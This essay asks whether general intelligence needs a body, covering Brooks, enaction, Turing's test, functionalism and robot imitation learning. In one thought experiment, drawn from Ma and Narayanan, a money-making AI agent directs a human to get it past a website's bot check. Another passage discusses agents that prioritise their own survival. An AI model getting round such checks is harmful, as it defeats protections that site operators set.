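Brooks explained these results by saying that "the world is its own best model". A robot doesn't need to store a description of the room if it can look again, and the room is always up to date. This comes close to the constitutive version, because looking and moving replace work that a conventional program would do with symbols.

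Brooks, like Moravec, also appealed to the timing of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, whereas writing is less than five thousand years old. He went further than Moravec and concluded that reasoning and language are fairly simple for a creature that can already move about and react. He realised that the same dates could instead suggest that symbols were the great invention that made later progress fast, and that engineers can start with symbols and skip the rest. He replied that mobile robots built on symbols had performed worse than robots like his own. That is a good answer for robots, but it doesn't address programs that don't have to move, such as theorem provers.

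Brooks described the hypothesis as empirical, to be judged by evidence. He has since admitted that language models became fluent without such grounding, which counts against the hypothesis as a claim about every kind of intelligence, although it may still hold for robots. Brooks put elephants in his title to answer critics who complained about what his robots couldn't do. He said it is unfair to claim that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. By the same reasoning, it is unfair to dismiss a machine that proves theorems because it can't walk.

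The fullest philosophical statement of the constitutive version appeared a year later in *The Embodied Mind*, by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They rejected the idea that the mind makes an inner copy of a world already divided into things and properties. One of their main examples was colour. The colours a person sees depend on the light reaching the eye, but also on the three types of cone in the human eye and how the nervous system compares their signals. Pigeons have more types of cone and probably see colours that people cannot imagine. They concluded that a creature brings forth its world through a history of perceiving and acting, a process they called enaction. Paolo and colleagues trace the "4E" approach in cognitive science partly to this book. That approach treats thinking as embodied, enactive, embedded in its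 surroundings and extended into tools such as notebooks.

The argument is convincing about colour, but it shows only that a creature with a different body would perceive a different world. A machine with infrared sensors would also perceive a different world from ours, and could still be intelligent. It is also hard to see how the cones in the eye could bear on whether 17 is a prime number. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, whom Paolo and colleagues also cite, argued that even abstract reasoning draws on bodily experience. People speak of prices as rising, for instance, perhaps because they have seen piles get higher as they grow. That may well be how people came to think about prices, but studies of human beings can't show that every possible mind must reason from bodily experience.

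### Having something at stake

An animal dies if it fails to keep warm, but a thermostat has no need of its own to keep a house warm. Defenders of the biological version of the argument think this difference explains a good deal about intelligence.

Paolo and colleagues argue that language models make things up because they lack any deep sense of care, including care about the truth, and that human feedback treats only the symptoms. They think agents that learned continuously from the world and prioritised their own continued existence would come to value truth, because mistakes could harm them. But selection for survival favours useful beliefs, which are not always true, and people with a great deal at stake still make things up. Training can also favour truth without putting the system in danger, for example by rewarding only valid proofs.

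In a broader proposal, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of Southern California, distinguish external embodiment, meaning interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, meaning the continuous monitoring and regulation of one's internal state. They say AI researchers have concentrated too much on the external kind. They argue that signals from inside the body are a different sort of data, because the brain has to keep temperature and blood sugar within narrow ranges. It therefore holds firm expectations about them and acts to correct any departure, whereas it can tolerate surprises in what it sees. These internal states in turn affect emotion, memory and the understanding of other people. When a dinner guest asks where the salt is, the host not only understands the words but also works out what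 the guest wants and prepares to reach for the salt.

Kadambi and colleagues have weaker evidence that models suffer from the lack of a body. They point to displays in which a few dots mark the joints of a human figure. People readily see a person in the dots, but a model given a slightly rotated image described it as a constellation. Google's Gemini 2.0 could not recognise the figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better without having a body, although small rotations could still cause errors. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and design to deal with such failures. The displays also test vision rather than the internal regulation that the team considers neglected.

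The team's paper appeared in *Neuron* in April 2026. In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) reports the team's view that engineers need not replicate human neurobiology, only simulate the role that internal states play in human reasoning. A system would, for example, delay answering when it was uncertain. This is a sensible suggestion for designing software, but it no longer requires the system to be alive.

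*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) develops the biological version in more detail. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio is an author of both papers. The paper describes two conditions that living things share. The first is that an organism is part of its environment, so events there can damage its senses, its limbs and even its way of choosing actions. The second is mortality, which means that an agent can enter a state that no action can get it out of. An ordinary computer simulation resets after such a failure, but a mortal agent gets no reset.

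Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how much control an agent has with a quantity called empowerment. Roughly, it is the maximum amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next. In symbols, it is the maximum of *I(A; S′)*, the mutual information between the action *A* and the later state *S′*, over all the ways of choosing *A*. If an agent has four actions and each reliably leads to a different outcome, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or two bits. If all four lead to the same outcome, its empowerment is zero, as it is for a dead agent. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high for a long time must therefore stay alive and avoid dead ends. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this pushes it to learn how the world works, since tricks that suit one task will fail when circumstances change. They also expect it to care for others whose help keeps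 its options open, though that seems less likely if the agent is much stronger than its neighbours.

They offer this as a framework for experiments with reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error from rewards. But if death can be a state in a simulation, a program can be mortal, and the biological version of the argument doesn't require a physical body. A stricter defender could say that a simulated death is only a number and that nothing is really at stake for the program. But the simulated agent might learn the same things and behave in the same way, so it is hard to see what real stakes add to intelligence. Real stakes might matter a great deal for whether the program is conscious, which is a separate question from whether it is intelligent.

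### How much of a body

Like Christov-Moore and colleagues, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) accept simulated bodies. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* defines embodiment as engagement with "a physical or virtual environment" through sensing and movement. They argue that AGI cannot emerge without it, partly because language gives only one interpretation of reality. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but messiness is a matter of degree and opinion. Even planning, they say, requires knowledge of physical limits such as how much weight a floor can bear. They also argue that any explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on somebody having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. But the person answering need not have eaten them, just as most people know that certain mushrooms are deadly without having tasted one.

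Tan and Jaiswal's second argument is about persuasion. No test for AGI is generally accepted, so informed people have to judge whether a system has reached it. Tan and Jaiswal believe that most careful researchers would not be fully convinced until the system had operated a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled conditions. They may be right about what would convince people, but a system could have general intelligence before giving such a demonstration, just as many people can drive before they take a driving test.

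Paolo and colleagues define embodiment even more broadly. They count anything that perceives its environment, interacts with it and learns from it as embodied, including an intelligent router that adapts to traffic on a telephone network. They consider the systems that recommend posts on social media to be closer to embodiment than language models were in 2024, because those systems learn almost entirely from interacting with users. They expected future personal assistants to count as embodied agents in a world of symbols.

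If a router has a body, then a language model that runs programs, sees the results and remembers them nearly has one too. The claim that intelligence needs a body may then be true, but engineers can meet the requirement with software. If a body has to be more like an animal's, the claim would rule out much more, but most of the arguments above would no longer support it. Harnad's argument requires only a camera or something similar, the argument from mortality requires only a program that can't be restarted, and none of the arguments requires fingers. Dreyfus's argument comes closest to requiring a human body, but neural networks have weakened it more than any of the others.

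### The only known examples

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though not necessarily sufficient. Their argument is simpler and doesn't depend on any theory of meaning or life. They observe that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent are embodied, and that the behaviour of octopuses and chimpanzees is continuous with that of people. Their definition of an embodied system covers any biological, physical or simulated system that is autonomous, keeps its identity over time, and both senses and acts on an environment.

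All the agreed examples are also made of carbon compounds and water, and all evolved. If a feature were necessary because every known case has it, intelligence would need carbon too, and the workshop's plans for artificial intelligence on silicon chips would be hopeless. So the examples alone can't show that a body is necessary, and Fellous and colleagues must have another reason for treating the body, but not the chemistry, as essential.

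It is plausible that perception and action help produce intelligence, but not that being made of carbon does. If someone replaced a creature's brain cells with silicon parts that did the same job, there is no obvious reason it would learn less. Without senses and limbs, though, it would have nothing to learn from. Acting also helps a creature learn what causes what. A toddler who pushes a cup off a table learns that pushing makes it fall, while somebody who only watches may mistake a coincidence for a cause.

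This is the best argument for the developmental version, and it probably explains a lot about how animals became intelligent, but it doesn't show that a body is necessary. Every bird, bat and insect that flies under its own power flaps its wings, and flapping clearly helps cause flight, but aeroplanes fly without it. Something other than a body might likewise supply what a mind needs. Text and video record a vast amount of what people have perceived and done, and a program that changes a line of code and runs it again is carrying out an experiment without handling a physical object. Judging whether such substitutes are good enough requires evidence, including evidence about people who have been unable to see, feel or move since birth.

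The argument also depends on the words "agreed-upon". Language models are the obvious candidates for intelligence without a body, but they are not on the agreed list because people disagree about whether they qualify, partly because they have no bodies. Anyone who leaves them off for that reason can't then use the list as evidence that bodies are necessary.

Fellous and colleagues handle the disputed cases by distinguishing simulated general intelligence, which they concede language models may already show, from actual general intelligence. The distinction makes sense for something like a storm, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them, and one that correctly simulates a proof has proved the theorem. For purely intellectual work, general intelligence seems more like addition than like a storm. Anyone who disagrees should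 be able to name an intellectual task that the simulated kind will always fail.

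## The case that intelligence needs no body

In 1948 Turing imagined a machine that would roam the countryside to educate itself. But in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which the body plays no part. The test is based on a game for three players. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

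Turing liked the imitation game because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration. A machine that cannot button a shirt is therefore not at a disadvantage if it can answer questions about shirts as a person would.

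Turing expected that engineers would have to teach an intelligent machine much as adults teach a child. It would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. He thought this need not matter much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education is possible if teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. A machine without limbs could still do its homework when told to. As an alternative, Turing suggested buying a machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things. He thought researchers should try both approaches.

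Turing guessed that the brain stores between ten billion and a million billion binary digits, mostly visual impressions, and that higher thinking uses only a very small fraction of them. He thought a billion would probably be enough to play the imitation game, and concluded that researchers could build the part of the brain that does higher thinking without building the rest. Moravec later agreed that reasoning is a small part of what a brain does, but concluded that researchers who imitated it had barely started.

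The evidence so far supports Turing on this. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes an experiment in which judges picked GPT-4.5, a language model with no body, as the human 73 percent of the time. But Turing's estimate of the storage required was much too low. The earlier GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and these take up thousands of times more storage than he allowed.

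But Turing's test can't show that the body is irrelevant to intelligence, because he assumed this when he chose a game that hides the body. In *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev (2023) criticise him for putting a wall between the judge and the machine, and say that most tests of AI have kept it. They also point out that Keller could see and hear until she was nineteen months old, and relied on touch afterwards. Her education therefore shows only that a mind can develop with few senses. Four deaf-blind students from a school at Zagorsk, who took degrees at Moscow State University, are a weaker example still. All four could speak before they lost their sight and hearing, and each kept some sight or hearing, although Soviet propagandists claimed that they had started out with no language or conscious thought at all.

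Efimov and colleagues define AGI as the ability of a robot to work in both virtual and physical settings, with and without words, so a machine without a body fails automatically. Like Turing, they are choosing what to count as intelligence. Pothos and Widdows compare Turing's line between physical and intellectual abilities with one in the 1854 report that led to written examinations for the British civil service, which aimed to separate "mechanical and intellectual labour". In that tradition, a person who could describe a broken boiler in writing and order the parts seemed more intelligent than the person who mended it. Snobbery may have influenced where the line was drawn, but it is still reasonable to ask whether a machine could do everything on the intellectual side.

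### The material and the pattern

Turing also argued that a thinking machine need not physically resemble a brain. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have used wheels and cards instead of electricity. With enough storage and speed, it could have run any program an electronic computer can, so electricity isn't essential to computing. Philosophers later developed a similar idea about minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that what makes something a thought or a pain is its role in a system, not what it is made of.

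Early functionalists described such roles with a machine table, which lists what a system does in each state for each input. A turnstile follows a short one. If it is locked and somebody inserts a coin, it unlocks; if it is unlocked and somebody pushes, it lets them through and locks again. A brass turnstile and a simulated one on a screen can follow the same table. On this theory, a mind follows a much longer table, probably one that gives the chance of each outcome instead of a fixed outcome.

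In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) used octopuses to argue for the theory. An octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, though their brains evolved separately. If mental states were physical and chemical states of the brain, the two animals would have to share one such state whenever they were hungry, and another for every other mental state they have in common. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one mental state they share has no matching brain state. The animals more plausibly share a pattern in which hunger makes them look for food and eating ends the hunger.

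If Putnam was right, a silicon chip could have a mind, but it doesn't follow that a mind could do without a body. Putnam called pain a functional state of "a whole organism", and his model included sense organs, motor organs and sensors that signal damage to the body. A robot could have all of these, but a program that only exchanges text has at most very limited versions of them.

Functionalists also disagree about where a system's inputs begin. If the input behind a belief about lemons is an actual lemon, a program that has only read about lemons stands in a different relation to them from a person who has squeezed one, and may have different beliefs. If the input is instead activity in particular human nerves, no machine can share our beliefs, however well it reasons. Anyone who wants to credit machines with thoughts needs a description between these two, broad enough to include keyboards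 and cameras but narrow enough to exclude a national economy, which has inputs and outputs but presumably no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats finding such a description as unfinished work. Functionalism therefore removes one objection to a bodiless mind but doesn't show that such a mind is possible.

In their 1975 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976, Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined such a system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns it can combine into larger expressions, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. They meant that anything generally intelligent will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and that engineers can organise any large enough symbol system to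 show general intelligence. They presented the hypothesis as a scientific law, like the germ theory of disease, that evidence could overturn.

Neural networks have made the word "necessary" doubtful, since they do a great deal without having been designed as symbol systems. Only "sufficient" matters to the question of bodies. Newell and Simon required behaviour that suits the system's ends "in any real situation", which must include catching a falling cup, so they did not mean that a computer can be intelligent while sealed off from the world. They also said that an expression designates an object only if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. A file name designates a file because a program can use the name to open or delete the file. The hypothesis is about what goes on inside an intelligent system, and a robot could satisfy it just as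 a desktop computer could.

### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept Harnad's point that symbols need grounding, but argue that a digital environment can provide it, as long as the environment has consistent rules and exists independently of the symbols. They define embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world", which is narrower than the usual sense because it excludes simulated bodies. They define an agent as anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in a continuous loop, so that its actions affect what it senses next.

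They collect five published definitions of intelligence and extract four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They say that anything with all four properties meets all five definitions, and they try to show that an agent could have each property without a body.

An agent with a *motive* ranks some situations above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, because it learns which symbols tend to occur together, not which are desirable. Values have to come from outside the symbols. For animals they come from survival, but Ma and Narayanan regard survival as just a long and difficult goal in a complicated environment. They think a sufficiently difficult goal in a sufficiently complicated digital environment would serve equally well.

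*Prediction* is the easiest of the four, since language models predict text very well and, in Ma and Narayanan's view, need no grounding to do it. Understanding *causes* is harder because an agent has to act and see what changes, but stopping a program on a server works as well for this as pushing a cup off a table.

*Learning from experience* requires a way to tell better results from worse and a way to reach the better ones. Ma and Narayanan point to programs that became superhuman at chess and Go by trial and error. They also cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, but it is a poor example because it learned mainly from structures scientists had already worked out. They conclude that three of the properties require grounding but none requires a body.

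A bodiless agent would need all of these properties at once, so showing that it could have each one separately is not quite enough. Ma and Narayanan therefore describe a single agent, a language model that runs on a server and moves around the internet. It stores files as its memory and writes programs to use as tools. A cooperative human sets its goals and carries out its instructions, but contributes no ideas.

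Suppose a human asks an AI agent to make a certain amount of money by a certain date. The agent might fix other people's code, process data or sell access to small programs. It would compare what each earned and do more of whatever paid best. When it needed to transfer money or get past a website's check for bots, it would tell the human what to do. Ma and Narayanan say such an agent could complete tasks as complex as the human could, assuming that computing power and energy cost nothing and that engineers have built the agent as well as possible.

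The helper has a body, but this affects how much the agent can get done and has little to do with whether the agent is intelligent. An architect who is paralysed and dictates the plans has still designed the house. A more serious problem is that someone who agrees with Dreyfus would deny that such an agent could succeed, however well engineers built it, and describing its success doesn't refute this. The thought experiment shows that nothing in the task obviously requires a body, but it would take real experiments to find out whether an agent could do it.

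### How much the definition decides

None of the five definitions of intelligence that Ma and Narayanan use mentions a body. All five come from other people, so Ma and Narayanan did not simply write a definition that left the body out. The psychologist David Wechsler, for example, described intelligence as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described it as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

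Ma and Narayanan make a debatable choice about motivation. They class feelings, consciousness and the ability to set oneself new goals as human properties, and allow that a program could be intelligent even if it cared about nothing and only followed orders. People who think only living things have real motives will disagree with this account of motivation, and the remark that survival is only a difficult goal is unlikely to persuade them. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other readings of the terms could lead to other conclusions.

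A bigger difficulty is that the properties come in degrees. A program that learns noughts and crosses by playing has a goal, predicts its opponent's replies, finds out what its moves lead to and improves with practice. It has all four properties to a small degree, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The argument therefore needs a standard for how broad an agent's abilities must be. If "a wide range of environments" means the range that people cope with, it includes kitchens and building sites, where an agent without a body would be useless.

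Ma and Narayanan answer an objection about physical intuition by describing intelligence as mastery over one's own environment, so an agent whose environment is digital needs no feel for physical objects. This result depends on their definition, which is reasonable and makes their conclusion about intelligence as such fairly convincing. But the argument doesn't show that a machine can reach human-level general capability without a body, because a machine might master its own surroundings and still be much narrower than a person.

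Ma and Narayanan answer two other objections. One is that computers already have bodies, since they occupy space. Their reply is that a different computer could run the same program and get the same result, so the hardware is incidental. This seems right, and few defenders of embodiment would count a metal case as a body anyway.

The other objection is that digital environments carry too little information compared with the real world. Ma and Narayanan cite the sampling theorem, which says that measuring a continuous signal at more than twice its highest frequency captures it completely. About 40,000 samples a second are enough for any sound that people can hear. Human senses have limits too, and beyond a certain resolution nobody can tell a picture from the real scene. This shows that a computer could store what a hand feels, but it doesn't answer Brooks's complaint that nobody has recorded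 it.

Ma and Narayanan call the shortage of information a practical problem and concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in machines with bodies. They may have conceded too much, because by late 2026 language models, not robots, were producing new mathematics.

### Whether a program can have a body

An agent that looks after files on a server might list a folder, find that a report is missing, restore it from a backup and list the folder again to check. It uses the list command rather like a sense and the restore command rather like a limb. Computer scientists described software in this way long before language models. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the University of Washington's "softbot", or software robot, which dealt with the internet on its user's behalf. Its effectors included e-mail and commands for moving files,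 and its sensors included early search services such as archie and gopher.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, used the softbot, a software agent, to answer Brooks. He argued that researchers can study complete agents in real environments without robots, because operating systems and databases are real environments. Software was also cheaper to experiment with and avoided what he called "thorny but peripheral" problems of the physical world. Brooks would have disputed "peripheral", since he thought perceiving and moving were most of the problem.

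Yet much of Brooks's own case applies to software. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) named situatedness and embodiment as separate cornerstones of his approach. A situated system, roughly, responds to its surroundings as they are at that moment. The agent on the server does this whenever it lists the folder again in case another user has changed something. Brooks's remark that the world is its own best model therefore applies to folders as well as physical spaces.

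The comparison has other limits. A file has no weight, and a command usually either works or returns an error, whereas a person holding a wet glass gets continuous feedback as it slips. An engineer can run a hundred copies of the agent, pause them all and restore any that are damaged, which is impossible with an animal. These differences matter to anyone who thinks intelligence depends on being in one place or on being mortal.

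Much of the disagreement disappears if Ma and Narayanan's agent counts as having a body, as it does by the broad standards of Tan and Jaiswal or of Paolo and colleagues. The two camps could then approve of the same machine while giving opposite answers about whether intelligence needs a body. Both also doubt that a system could become intelligent by predicting text without ever acting. Turing's test is more permissive, because a system that only predicted text would pass if it talked well enough.

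Even the shared requirement of grounding is easy to meet. Ma and Narayanan count human feedback as a source of grounding, and ordinary chatbots get this feedback in training, when people choose which of a model's answers they prefer.

Both sides can agree that an agent without a body acts, observes and learns. They still disagree about whether experience of space, weight and contact teaches something that general intelligence requires and that the agent can't learn another way. Ma and Narayanan say that a machine could in principle learn about gravity from images, but admit that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire a full physical intuition. The answer could well vary with the kind of work, since a nurse more plausibly needs such experience than a tax lawyer does.

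### Human minds and other minds

Pothos and Widdows hold that no one can understand human intelligence without considering the body, but that a general idea of intelligence should allow for agents with very different bodies, or none. This would explain why studies of people tell us so little about machines. They note that physicists built quantum mechanics partly from familiar ideas such as waves and particles, and that its hardest concepts, such as superposition, have no counterpart in bodily experience. Human thought therefore seems to rely on the body, but physicists still learned to calculate with superposition, so a mind can use mathematics to reason beyond its bodily experience.

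Later in the same paper, however, Pothos and Widdows list embodiment as one of four elements of intelligence, along with invention, inference and self-awareness. They argue that a body creates needs and provides a check on beliefs. They introduce the list as an account of how people came to compose symphonies and devise scientific theories, and it makes sense as that, but it contradicts their earlier position if applied to intelligence in general.

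In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, includes embodiment among 23 constraints on general intelligence. Bakshi cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who could still reason logically but had lost the use of bodily signals and made bad decisions. But even Bakshi, who favors embodiment, judges that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". This seems correct, since the patients are evidence only about human decisions.

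Bakshi's list consists of properties without which a system must fail in some substantial class of tasks. Embodiment would qualify on the basis of physical tasks alone, so its inclusion doesn't show that a bodiless machine would reason badly. Bakshi defends the moderate claim that a body provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. Ma and Narayanan could accept this, because their agent learns from acting as well as from language, and because a machine might lack some of the structures of human thought and still be generally intelligent.

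## The case that robots will learn dexterity

Several companies exist largely to prove Moore's forecast about dexterity wrong. They regard dexterity as a learning and engineering problem that more data, more computing power and better hardware will solve, much as they did for fluent language. Physical Intelligence wants to build one model that "will control any robot to do any task". Two of its researchers, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, think that larger models and more varied data will do for robots what they did for language and vision, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. A rival company, Generalist, describes its goal as "physical AGI". The Robot Report names Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among those who expect a similar approach to produce humanoids that can perform surgery or work as butlers "within a few short years".

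All of them would profit from being right. Tesla is developing humanoids, and Nvidia sells chips that other companies use to train theirs. Investors including Sequoia valued Physical Intelligence at $5.6 billion in November 2025, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The companies also run most of the tests that support their view, and they choose the tasks.

### From camera image to movement

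Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind both use *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one with about five billion parameters. It works in a cycle:

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including some from the past few seconds, and the robot's joints report their positions.
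2. A large network, which engineers had already trained on pictures and text, processes these together with an instruction such as "peel vegetables" and a smaller step such as "pick up the peeler".
3. A second, smaller network uses the activity inside the first to produce the next 50 movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them five times until they form a sensible path.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of those movements, and the cycle repeats with new images.

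Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so the model plans one second ahead and carries out a third to a half of the plan before replacing it.

Because the large network has already learned from the web, the robot can follow a request such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". But it cannot learn from the web how tightly to hold the spoon. The model receives no data from touch sensors, so Brooks's objection about touch fully applies to it.

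Engineers train these models mainly by imitation, using recordings of teleoperation. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

*loss = −log π(a | o, ℓ)*

Here *o* is what the robot sensed, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* is what the teleoperator did, and *π(a | o, ℓ)* is the probability the policy gave that action. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Joint angles vary continuously, so in practice the smaller network uses an approximation of this formula, but the principle is the same one used to train a language model to predict the next word.

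### Why small errors grow

The loss measures mistakes only in situations that the demonstrator got into, but a working robot also gets into others. A person demonstrating how to button a shirt seldom drops the button, so the recordings contain little about how to recover from dropping it. A robot that drops it faces an unfamiliar scene and is more likely to make another mistake.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. If a policy errs with probability *e* in the situations that the demonstrator met, the extra cost over *T* steps can be as high as *eT²*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gave a better guarantee for a policy that has also learned from corrections to its own mistakes. If that policy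 errs with probability *e* in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most *ueT*, where *u* is the most that one mistake can cost if an expert takes over right after it.

If buttoning a shirt takes 200 steps and the robot gets one in a thousand wrong, it has an 18 percent chance of making at least one mistake. If the first mistake spoils everything after it, the robot will take about 19 wrong steps on average, which is within the first formula's limit of 40. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the average to about 71, nearly four times as many. If the robot has instead learned to recover within five steps, the average is 200 × 0.001 × 5, or one wrong step, and doubling the task only raises it to two.

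The improvement depends on the robot being able to recover from its mistakes. A robot can pick up a dropped towel and start again, but it can't repair a broken egg. When a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the second formula is then no better than the first.

Ross and colleagues collected corrections by letting the learner act, asking an expert what to do in each situation it reached, adding the answers to the data and retraining it. They tested this on video games, including a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros*. With a real robot, a person usually watches and takes over when something goes wrong.

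Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) compares choosing among fixed options, such as words or chess moves, with choosing a quantity, such as how far to turn a wrist. The error grows at most as a power of the task's length with fixed options, but it can grow exponentially with quantities if the learned policy is smooth and has no randomness, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. This may partly explain why imitation worked for text long before it worked for hands, and the explanation doesn't depend on how long ago either skill evolved.

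According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a better learning algorithm will not remove the problem, so engineers have to change the form of the policy or the data. Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies do better when they learn from varied demonstrations, generate actions from random numbers, and commit to several movements at a time. The π0.7 model does all three.

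Action chunking, which means committing to several movements at a time, seems to help because the robot learns to predict the demonstrator's actions from an earlier moment. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested policies that decided at every step but relied on an older observation. They did about as well as chunking, so having fewer decisions to get wrong cannot be the main reason it works. A robot working this way reacts late, though. It may act on old images for half a second, far longer than a person takes to start adjusting a grip.

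### Learning from practice

A policy that only imitates can at best equal its demonstrations, and demonstrations given by teleoperation are often slow. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), also at Physical Intelligence, therefore let robots practise. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A separate network learned from these attempts to predict how many steps remained before success, so its prediction rose suddenly when the robot fumbled. The method then labelled an action "positive" if things had gone sufficiently better than predicted, and "negative" otherwise. The policy trained on all the labelled attempts, including the bad ones. When the robot went back to work, the engineers set the label to "positive" so that the policy would favour the better actions.

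Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items that the robots completed successfully per hour, and roughly halved their failures. In a simpler test with T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and their output rose by half without any corrections from people. With cardboard boxes, output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

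These results partly address the worry about compounding errors, since the robots were learning from situations they had caused. But people still had to judge the attempts, step in when things went badly wrong, and put everything back for the next try. The method explores little and mostly refines what the robot can already nearly do, so it would not help much with a task at which the robot never succeeds. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reported improvements on finer work, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw, from a few hours of data.

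### Where the data comes from

No source of training data is both cheap and complete.

| Source | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High: every example takes a robot, a skilled person and real time | Most of what a hand would feel, and quick, fluid movement |
| Devices that people wear or hold | Lower: people can work without a robot | The robot's own arms and motors |
| Existing video of people | Very low | Forces, motor commands and exact movement in depth |
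| Simulation | Low per attempt, once someone has built the simulator | Accurate friction, and how soft materials bend |
| The robot's own practice | High: robot time, supervision, resetting and breakages | Whatever the robot never tries |

In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, a 2025 editorial for *Science Robotics*, the University of California, Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says that simulation works well for training robots to fly, walk or do backflips. It is unreliable for training them to handle objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. That would explain why a robot can do a somersault before it can button a shirt. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but Goldberg does not expect computers to recover precise finger movements from it in the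 foreseeable future.

Generalist tries to avoid these problems by having people do ordinary jobs while using cheap recording devices, including pairs of handheld grippers. It says teleoperators are slower and clumsier because they see badly, feel no force and must cope with a delay. Someone holding a gripper feels at least some of the resistance directly. The recording will show how they responded to it, although a device needs suitable sensors to measure the force itself.

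### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of video and motor commands, which many people and robots had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as the vision-language model would be 100,000 years away.

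Goldberg does not expect the wait to be that long. He accepts that data and learning will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so the disagreement is about when they will arrive. The calculation assumes that robots need as much data as chatbots, that an hour of handling objects is as useful for training as an hour of reading, and that data collection will not speed up.

The first assumption is doubtful. A vision-language-action model starts with a network already trained on web data, so it does not have to learn what a spoon is from robot data. Brooks's standard for dexterity is a six-year-old, who has had only three or four years of waking experience. Moravec would answer that evolution gave the child a great deal before birth. That is fair, but nobody knows how much data a robot would need to make up for it.

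The third assumption depends on how many robots there are. One thousand robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of experience in a century, and 100,000 robots would do it in a year. But nobody will pay for 100,000 robots until they are useful, and they may not be useful until they have been trained on that data.

Goldberg's solution is to start with narrow jobs. Engineers would combine learning with older methods based on geometry and physics, make a robot reliable enough to sell, and use the data it records at work to teach it related skills. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting machines built this way, so he too has a commercial interest. Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take the company about 18,000 years, and the data would cover only parcels.

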